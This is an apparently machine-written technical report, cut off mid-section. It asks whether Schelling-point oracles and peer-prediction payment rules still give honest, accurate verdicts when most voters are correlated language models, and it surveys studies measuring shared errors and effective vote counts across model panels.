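# Can Schelling-point truth mechanisms stay honest when most voters are correlated AI models?

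## How paying voters to agree is meant to produce the truth

A Schelling-point mechanism pays voters for matching other voters, on the theory that the truth is the easiest answer for them to converge on. Designers use one when checking the answer directly would cost too much, or when the parties trust no single person to supply it. The main use is the oracle, a system that gives a contract or market facts about the outside world that it cannot check itself. A program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) can verify a signature or a sum, but it cannot find out the temperature in Berlin or who won an election. A Schelling-point oracle asks a group of voters, pays those who agree with the group, and passes the group's answer on as fact.

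The theory was developed for human voters who each had their own observations and sources. Language models can now do the same work, and if they do, most of the votes may come from copies or close variants of a few models. A mechanism can get such voters to report their beliefs honestly even when those beliefs are false, and it can fail to get honest reports even when the beliefs are true.

### Focal points

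The underlying idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) studied people who gain by making the same choice but cannot talk to each other. In the best-known example, two strangers must meet in New York tomorrow without having arranged a time or place. Countless answers would work equally well, but many of Schelling's students chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and later writers also call it a Schelling point.

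Nothing in this account ties focal points to truth. Schelling argued that an outcome becomes focal through prominence, uniqueness, simplicity, precedent or some other feature that sets it apart, and that feature can be arbitrary. People who must agree on a letter of the alphabet have to use whatever signal they can find, so they will settle on R if a sign on the wall tells them to choose R when in doubt. He thought that even fact-finding reports often settle negotiations less through their facts than by giving both sides one specific suggestion. A mechanism that uses focal points to find the truth therefore also depends on the truth standing out to the voters more than anything else they could agree on.

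### SchellingCoin

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, based a data feed on that premise. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) begins with two prisoners in separate rooms who go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. One number is 100000, and the rest are numbers like 14237 and 81259. Random choices would match one time in eight, but most people pick 100000 because each expects the other to find it special. Buterin then wrote that the truth is arguably the strongest focal point. Police rely on this when they question suspects separately, because suspects who tell the truth will agree without having to coordinate their stories as liars must.

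SchellingCoin applies the argument to a number such as the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency. It runs in four steps:

1. Each voter chooses a price and submits a hash of that price and the voter's own address. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from its input and very hard to turn back into it.
2. Each voter then reveals the price. The program discards any price that does not match the hash.
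3. The program sorts the remaining prices from lowest to highest.
4. Every voter whose price falls between the 25th and the 75th percentile earns a reward, and the median becomes the official price.

The hash keeps voters, in Buterin's phrase, "in the dark" while they choose. They cannot see the other votes, so the real price is the only value they can expect those votes to cluster around. *Advanced Contract Programming Example* (Buterin, 2014) turns the scheme into working code with two additions. Each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, which is the money the voter puts at risk, and voters outside the middle range lose a little of their stake. In the test run, seven voters submit prices from 125 to 135 with stakes between 150 and 900. One of them reveals a number that does not match the hash and drops out. The stake-weighted median of the remaining votes is 127, which becomes the official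 price. The voters at 126, 127 and 128 earn a reward, and those at 125, 133 and 135 pay a penalty.

The program compares the voters' prices only with each other, never with the market, and the argument for its accuracy depends on who the voters are. Buterin reasoned that no single voter can move the result if there are a very large number of separate voters who do not communicate. A party that controls more than half of the votes can set the median wherever it likes. He expected trouble to begin somewhere between those cases but did not say where.

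### Two equilibria

A yes-or-no question shows the logic more plainly. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, considers a vote in which everyone who sides with the majority receives a reward P and everyone else receives nothing. For a single voter the payoffs are:

| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the true answer | P | 0 |
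| Most others vote for the false answer | 0 | P |

If everyone else votes for the same answer, a voter who switches to the other one gives up the reward P, whether the shared answer is true or false. Nobody gains by changing alone, so unanimous truth and unanimous falsehood are both equilibria, and they pay the same. Let q be the probability that a voter assigns to the majority choosing the true answer. Voting for that answer earns qP on average and voting against it earns (1 − q)P, so the voter should choose the true answer exactly when q exceeds one half. The voter's own opinion about the facts matters only as evidence of how others will vote.

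The payment rule therefore rewards agreement on a false answer as much as agreement on a true one, so only the salience of the truth leads voters to choose it. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) illustrates this with two cases. In one, the truth is B and 20% of the voters are attackers who vote A. In the other, the truth is A and 80% of the voters are attackers who vote B. The program receives the same votes in both cases, 80% for B and 20% for A.

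Salience also has less influence when another answer pays more. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points*, a 2018 overview by the oracle project Witnet, describes an experiment in which about 90% of subjects chose the focal answer when every match paid the same. That share fell markedly when matching on a less obvious answer paid more. The P + epsilon attack, a conditional bribe that need never be paid, exploits the same weakness.

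Even without bribes, careful reasoning about the other voters can lead a voter away from the truth. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, analysed games that pay two players for matching answers. A player who recognises a woodcock in a picture may type "bird", because the other player may not know woodcocks. They proved that paying for agreement supports an equilibrium in which players report what is common knowledge between them, which can be much less than each of them knows.

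In a more extreme example of theirs, a situation is X, Y or Z, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The right answer is A in situation X and B in the other two. Amanda can tell only whether the situation is X, and Ben can tell only whether it is Z. When Ben has ruled out Z, he thinks X slightly more likely than Y, so his honest answer is A. When Amanda has ruled out X, she knows that the answer is B, but she puts a 58% chance on Y, where Ben will say A, so she expects to earn more by saying A too. Once Amanda always says A, Ben does best to always say A as well. Both end up reporting A every time, although B is right 60% of the time, and even in situation Z, where both know that the answer is B.

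### Three families of mechanism

SchellingCoin is a coordination-game oracle, a type that pays voters directly for giving the common answer or one close to it. Truthcoin, an earlier design by Paul Sztorc, lets the holders of a special coin vote on the outcomes of prediction markets and takes the majority's answer. In Witnet, the voters are computers. The network picks nodes at random, each node fetches the requested data from the web, and the protocol compares the results.

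Peer prediction scores a report by its statistical relation to other reports, without knowing the truth. It is meant to fix the woodcock problem, so that a voter with an unusual signal (what the voter privately observes or believes) still earns the most by reporting it. The designer hopes for a truthful equilibrium, in which everyone reports honestly and nobody gains by changing alone. Waggoner and Chen proved that, without assumptions about how the voters' information is related, no such rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who changes alone loses money) that elicits more than common knowledge. They also proved that, under very weak conditions, every such rule has an equilibrium in which voters ignore their signals.

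Stake-weighted dispute votes require voters to put money at risk. In the version Buterin describes, voters deposit units of the system's own currency, vote with a weight proportional to their deposit, and share the question fee if they are in the majority. Many current systems hold a vote only when someone objects. An optimistic oracle, such as UMA's, accepts a proposed answer unless someone posts a bond to dispute it. Buterin sketched a different way to object, in which a challenger stakes fifty times the normal reward and the system splits into two copies, one for each answer. Voting for the truth is then the only equilibrium, provided that users abandon the copy with the false answer, so the mechanism relies on people outside the vote to recognise the truth.

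### Honest voters can be unanimously wrong

Honesty here means reporting one's own signal as it is, while accuracy is how often a report or verdict matches the truth. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives an example of honest reports that were inaccurate. Four language models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each worked alone on a physics problem about the number of revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. All four answered 2,500, but the answer key gives 3,536. The two figures differ by a factor of the square root of two, which fits Liu's interpretation that the models shared a modelling assumption rather than made an arithmetic error.

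None of the four had a reason to misreport. Nobody paid them to agree, and none saw another's work. Yet a mechanism that paid for agreement would have paid all four in full and given nothing to a fifth voter who answered 3,536. Conversely, a voter who copies a correct verdict without looking at the question is accurate but not honest.

In Liu's tests, the panel was unanimously wrong on only six of 198 graduate-level science questions and almost never on competition mathematics, where wrong answers tended to differ. Two of the six were grading artefacts, and in another the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

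### Three ways in which AI voters can be correlated

Voters may share a wrong belief, which breaks the premise that the truth is the most salient answer, because they can converge on a mistake just as easily. In the simplest case, the panel is one model asked several times. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a medical examination. All eight agreed at once on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong.

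Different models share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Part of that gap comes from weak models, the worst of which scored 57.7%. Using better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

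A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows what is at stake. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would jointly accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. If the worse model also made every error the better one made, they would jointly accept 5%, even though neither model's accuracy had changed. An observer cannot tell from the votes alone which case holds.

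Voters may also follow the same decision procedure. The payoff table assumes that one voter can change sides while the others stay put, but copies of one model change sides together, as a block. A comment in *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, observes that players who know they are software copies of each other can reason as if they were choosing for all. If the block makes up the majority, the only possible outcomes are that everyone votes for the truth or everyone votes for a falsehood, and both pay P. The reward then gives voters no reason to prefer either one. In practice, random sampling and different prompts make copies less than perfectly alike, so the block is a limiting case.

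Voters who share a procedure may agree on an answer for reasons that have little to do with the question. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice coordination puzzles from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched each other as well as people did, and models from the same family matched more often. But the models relied on different cues than people did, such as the order of the options. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often reasoned at length and then picked the first item of a list that the researchers had shuffled. An option's position is a shared artefact, a feature that all voters can detect and agree on but that says little or nothing about the truth. The puzzles had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would abandon an answer they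 knew to be true in favour of such a cue.

Finally, voters may see or copy the same material, and then their votes are no longer separate observations. Buterin gave a hypothetical example in 2014. If MtGox were the most popular of several bitcoin exchanges, voters might all learn to quote its price. If hackers then broke into MtGox and the price collapsed only there, each voter would still do best by quoting that price, because the others would. Language models that send the same query to the same search engine would face a similar problem.

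A voter who copies another voter gives up honesty as well as independence, because the copied answer replaces the voter's own signal. Copying is tempting because it takes less effort than finding one's own answer, as Kauri notes in discussing Truthcoin. Hashing the votes prevents copying until the reveal, but it doesn't prevent a source that every voter has already read from influencing their votes.

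## How many independent votes a panel of language models contains

A larger panel gives a more reliable verdict only if the added voters make different mistakes from those already on it. A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the correlated panel does. For the panels of language models that researchers have measured, this number is usually between one and four, even when dozens of models vote.

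### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for large panels comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, and that probability must exceed one half. Voters must also be right or wrong independently, so that knowing whether one is right does not help to predict whether another is. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time on a panel of nine and about 98% of the time on a panel of 101.

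Secret voting does not make voters independent in this sense, because they may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked under the same distracting conditions. If one voter is right, the shared evidence was probably not misleading, so the others are more likely to be right too. Language models trained on much the same text share another cause of error.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a large electorate can find the truth under a weaker condition than independence. The condition concerns the covariance between two voters' errors, which measures how far they tend to err in the same direction. For n voters, the average covariance over all pairs is

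κ = (1 / n(n − 1)) × the sum of cov(i, j) over all pairs of different voters i and j.

The probability of a correct verdict approaches one as the electorate grows if κ shrinks to zero, each voter's expected vote points to the true answer, and the average variance of the votes grows more slowly than the electorate. People who are correlated only with their friends and colleagues can satisfy the condition on κ, because almost all pairs of voters become uncorrelated as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the electorate.

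An electorate of language models is unlikely to satisfy the condition on κ. If five models each cast a fifth of the votes, about one pair of voters in five consists of two copies of the same model, however many votes there are. The average covariance then stays well above zero unless the errors of different models offset each other. Pivato cites a related result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who showed that an electorate drawing on a few unreliable sources cannot be more reliable than those sources. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a correlated panel of excellent voters can still give excellent verdicts, though adding voters no longer guarantees an improvement.

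### The effective number of votes

The formula for the effective number of votes follows from the variance of an average. Record each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that there are k voters, that each voter's errors have variance σ², and that the errors of every pair have correlation r. The share of the panel that is wrong then has variance

(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r].

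For n independent voters the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The panel is equivalent to k independent votes when r = 0 and to one when r = 1. As k grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/r, and adding more voters cannot raise it above that limit.

| Error correlation r | 3 voters | 9 voters | 100 voters | Ceiling |
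|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 9.17 | 10.00 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 2.56 |
| 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

### Nine models worth two votes

The middle row of the table uses a value measured by Kohli (2026) in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

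The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. Five of the models were worth 1.96 votes on average, so the other four added only 0.22.

Kohli simulated independent votes using each model's own pattern of mistakes, separately for sentence pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority and 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B.

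Unanimity was a weak guarantee of correctness. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). With independent voting, the rate would have been about 0.02%. On another 22 pairs, every model was wrong, but they split between the two wrong labels. A mechanism that pays for agreement would have paid every voter in full on the 29 unanimous errors, as with the physics problem in Liu's test.

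The result hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' answers more random. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. The effective number was 2.35 on a second set of sentence pairs, 2.48 on a task with two possible explanations of a story, and 1.99 on a task that compares two chatbot answers. On those three tasks, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But a mechanism would need to know the right answers to identify that model in advance.

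Kohli also estimated that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three sentence tasks, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people because Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels from the same hundred that defined the correct answer. When most people chose one label, that label was correct by definition, so people as a group could not be wrong as all nine models could. Some of the models' errors are also debatable, since 36 of the 51 pairs that every model got wrong came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most. But the models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity does not explain most of the loss.

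### Agreement on the same wrong answer

When two models are both wrong, a mechanism that pays for agreement is more vulnerable if they choose the same wrong answer, because that answer can then win the vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

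Some of the agreement had an obvious cause, as with two closely related Llama models that chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.9% of the time, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. An observer who sorted voters by developer would have counted these two as independent.

The comparison with random choice assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Exam writers often include a wrong option that matches a common mistake, and independent voters would also converge on it. The measure leaves out how often two models are wrong together, since it covers only the questions on which both fail.

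Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that takes accuracy into account. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, which looks like similarity but is only shared success. Their measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

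Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means no more agreement than independence predicts, and one means complete agreement. CAPA assumes that wrong options are equally tempting.

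### Question difficulty

Errors can also correlate because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.9 on four questions out of five and with probability 0.3 on the fifth, which is misleading, and that voters err independently on any given question. Each voter is right 78% of the time overall. Across all the questions, the voters' errors have a correlation of 0.34, so the panel can never be worth more than three independent votes. A very large electorate would be right on all the ordinary questions and wrong on all the misleading ones, so it would be right 80% of the time, only two percentage points more than a single voter.

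In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) asked how much of the measured similarity between models comes from this source. They reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face answers with a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty, so that an option every model tends to pick no longer counts as evidence of similarity. The excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

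However, a second experiment showed that the correction can remove too much. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models appeared nearly uncorrelated. Without other models for comparison, the statistical model attributed every shared mistake to the difficulty of the question. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers. If all the available models share a blind spot, the method will therefore classify it as difficulty. The researchers concluded that they could not tell which explanation was correct for Helm. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

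The verdict is equally wrong under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If models fail because they learned the same mistake, a voter with other sources may correct them, but if the evidence itself is misleading, a different voter will probably fail too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem as a tension between Condorcet's two conditions, independence and competence. Independence becomes plausible once an analyst accounts for all the common causes, but then voters are more often wrong than right on some questions, and on those a larger majority is more likely to be wrong.

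Repeated answers from a single model are an extreme case of correlated votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimation (rough estimates of unknown quantities). Across questions, the correlation between a model's answers was about 0.91 for the median model, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 votes. Averaging them removed the random variation between answers but left the error they all shared. Subtracting a model's average error on each question in each run of the experiment left two answers from the same run almost uncorrelated, at between −0.01 and 0.03. Subtracting only the average for each question left a correlation that reached 0.65 for one model, because some runs had used different versions of the prompt.

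### Forecasts

Voters in an oracle that settles prediction markets may have to judge an outcome that is still unclear. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models share errors on questions about the future. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The error was the stated probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

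Spiro concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". By the formula above, they would be worth about 1.2 votes. But even forecasters who have nothing in common have highly correlated errors by this measure, because their errors are calculated from the same outcome. Every forecaster's error is positive when a question resolves to no and negative when it resolves to yes. Two forecasters who drew random numbers between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75 on questions that resolve to yes half the time. The figure of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias. It is also not clearly comparable with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro quotes from earlier research on human forecasters, unless that research used the same definition of error and similar questions.

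The direction of the errors is better evidence, since all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If they shared that tendency as voters, each could honestly report that an event had probably happened when it had not.

Spiro then tested whether the models' bias had spread to people, which would reduce the value of adding human voters to a panel. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community moved slightly towards the models' forecasts. Movement towards the true outcome explained this shift, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so it could easily have missed one. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled than most people, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate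 than any of the models'.

Spiro suggests that the models learned their bias from human writing. Across five subject areas, the pattern of human bias before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with that of the models. Five data points can't establish that explanation, but if it is true, human voters will share some of the models' errors even if they never consult a model.

### Models released in 2026

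Most of these measurements are of models from 2025 or earlier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effective numbers of votes in the table come from applying the formula to Chen's average correlations.

| Task | Models | Error correlation | Effective votes | Questions every model missed |
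|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier benchmarks | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 16 of 480 |
| Harder multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 6 of 200 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 5 of 63 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA), multiple choice | 52 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0 of 130 |

The science result excludes some of the newest reasoning models because Chen's data on them were incomplete. It also depends on the question format. Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, so the models had to write their own answers. At least one model had answered each question correctly when given options, but all the models failed the same 10 questions without them. Options give weak models a chance to guess correctly, but they also make it easier for wrong voters to choose the same answer. An oracle where voters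 enter a price may therefore fail in different ways from one where they choose yes or no.

Chen also compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the six. In the electorate described earlier, where five models each cast a fifth of the votes, these values would give an average correlation of about 0.50 and a ceiling of about two independent votes.

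Choosing models from different developers helps less. On the easier questions in Chen's data, the average correlation was 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 between families. On the harder ones, it was 0.40 and 0.38. Kohli's most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested mixed pairs with 15 open models and simple classifiers that read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell. Joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, and a less similar partner may be less accurate.

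The correlation between two models can also differ greatly from task to task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from the desired ones. These deviations correlated at 0.90 on average within one cluster of models, but at only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, or 0.09 after adjusting for the difficulty of each question. In Kohli's test, models from Anthropic and Google, the companies that make Claude and Gemini, correlated at 0.60. A designer therefore can't assume that a pair's correlation on one task will hold on another.

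### Whether correlation rises with capability

More accurate models made more similar mistakes in both leaderboard studies. If that pattern holds, progress in AI will reduce the number of independent votes in a panel. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy on Helm was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and a shared developer with 2.2 points more. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increase was about 1.4 points for accuracy and 6.6 for a shared developer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

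Goel and colleagues doubted that question difficulty explained the trend, because similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions and slightly higher on the hardest. The trend was steeper among models trained further to follow instructions. For example, CAPA between a Falcon model and a Llama model of similar size was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-trained versions. Developers may be using similar data for this later training.

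Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of the trend. Suppose that 2% of the official answers are wrong and that good models answer those questions correctly. Those questions would make up 5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but 40% of those of a model that scores 95%. Two excellent models would seem to share many mistakes on questions they both got right. None of the leaderboard figures above rules this out, and Jo and colleagues showed how much the measured similarity depends on the definition of independence.

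Newer data are inconclusive on whether correlation rises with accuracy. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, less than the average of 2.09 for panels of seven, which is consistent with a rise. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, however, Claude and Gemini were the two best performers and also the least correlated. Chen found that the newest models still fail together on some questions but did not measure whether correlation rises with accuracy. The evidence that it does therefore comes mainly from older models on multiple-choice tests. The evidence that correlation has remained high in 2026 is firmer.

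Verdicts may improve even if correlation rises. Under Gorbett and colleagues' formula, two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.3, will both accept 8.8% of them. If the error rate falls to 5% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, they will both accept only 3.1%. But the second model will then share 62% of the first one's errors, up from 44%, so a dissenting vote will expose a smaller proportion of them.

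### Panels with the same correlation and different verdicts

The effective number of votes depends only on pairs of voters, and a verdict depends on the whole panel. Consider two panels of three voters, in which each voter is wrong on 20% of questions and each pair is wrong together on 10%:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is wrong | 70% | 60% |
| Exactly one voter is wrong | 0% | 30% |
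| Exactly two voters are wrong | 30% | 0% |
| All three are wrong | 0% | 10% |

In both panels the error correlation is 0.375 and the effective number of votes is 1.7. Yet on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong 30% of the time in panel A and 10% of the time in panel B. Unanimous verdicts are always right in panel A but wrong one time in seven in panel B.

Chen proved that for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong together. In practice, estimates of joint failure based on pairs have been too low. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations on MATH-500 predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems, but they did so on 5.2%. The prediction was exact for two models and fell further short as Chen added more. A designer who wants to know how often the whole panel fails must therefore count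 such failures on questions with known answers. That takes many questions, because Chen's 17 failures in 330 problems are compatible with a true rate between 3% and 8%.

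## Peer-prediction payments when voters share more than the truth

If fifteen models carry only as much information as two or three independent voters, no payment rule can supply what the panel doesn't know. Peer prediction might still get each model to report what it knows, and most peer-prediction rules have a proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium, often the best-paid one. These proofs assume that each voter has only one signal to report. Language models that read the same question share much besides that signal, and the rules can pay them more for reporting those other things.

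The rules are easiest to compare on one example. Two models answer many yes-or-no questions, and the true answer is yes half the time. Each model identifies the correct answer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%.

### A scoring rule and a common prior

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the original peer-prediction rule in 2005. According to Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, it was the first to make honesty a strict equilibrium without any check against the truth. The rule treats a voter's report as a forecast of what another voter will report:

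1. The voter reports a signal.
2. The designer calculates how likely each possible report from a peer is, given that signal.
3. The designer looks at what a randomly chosen peer reported and pays the voter by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters earn the most on average by stating their true probabilities.

With a logarithmic scoring rule, the payment is

log₂ P(peer's report | voter's report),

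plus a constant if the designer wants to avoid negative payments. In the example, a model that sees yes expects the other to report yes with probability 0.68. An honest report earns 0.68 log₂ 0.68 + 0.32 log₂ 0.32, or −0.90 on average. A false report of no would commit the model to a forecast of only 32% for yes, and it would earn −1.30.

According to Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, the designer must know the full common prior to run this rule, meaning the probabilities that all voters assign to every combination of signals before they see their own. (The Bayesian truth serum avoids this by also asking voters to predict the other votes.) The voters' signals must also depend on each other, because if the statistic used for scoring is independent of a voter's own signal, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one (Koren, 2026, *Theorist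 Toolbox*).

Even with the right prior, honesty may not be the most profitable equilibrium. If both models always answer yes, each earns log₂ 0.68, or −0.56, which is more than the −0.90 from honest reporting, and neither gains by changing alone. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which reports do not depend on signals. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that, for two voters and a single yes-or-no question, any rule that asks only for signals and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

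It is unclear whether people exploit such equilibria. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) lists three experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the advantage of constant answers by comparing voters across several questions. In the simplest version, two voters both answer question 1, only the first answers question 2, and only the second answers question 3. The payment is A − B, where

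- A is 1 if the voters give the same answer to question 1, and 0 otherwise;
- B is 1 if the first voter's answer to question 2 is the same as the second voter's answer to question 3, and 0 otherwise.

B measures how often the two would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. If both always answer yes, A and B are both 1 and the payment is zero. If they answer by tossing coins, even biased ones, A and B have the same average, so the payment averages zero. In the example, honest models earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

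The subtraction also solves the woodcock problem, in which a voter with an unusual signal hides it. Suppose a peer reports yes on 10% of questions overall, but on 30% of those where the voter's own signal is yes. Under a simple payment for agreement, the voter should answer no, which matches the peer 70% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, answering yes earns an average of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and answering no earns 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20. The voter should therefore answer yes whenever the signal makes a yes from the peer more likely than usual, even if the peer is still more likely to say no.

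If each voter is right with probability p and the true answer is yes with probability π, honest voters earn an average of

2(2p − 1)²π(1 − π).

The closed form printed in the paper omits the factor of 2. The payment shrinks as questions become more predictable, falling from 0.18 to 0.03 if 95% of them resolve to yes. An oracle with predictable questions therefore has to multiply the payments by a large factor to cover the cost of finding the answer.

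Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that it is an equilibrium for all voters to make full effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Voters may differ in accuracy, but each must be right more than half the time when making an effort. They must also be unable to tell the questions apart before working on them, and unable to collude with the peers they are compared with. If all voters invert their answers, they earn as much as if all are honest, but Dasgupta and Ghosh considered inverting unnatural and risky for the voters.

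### More than two answers

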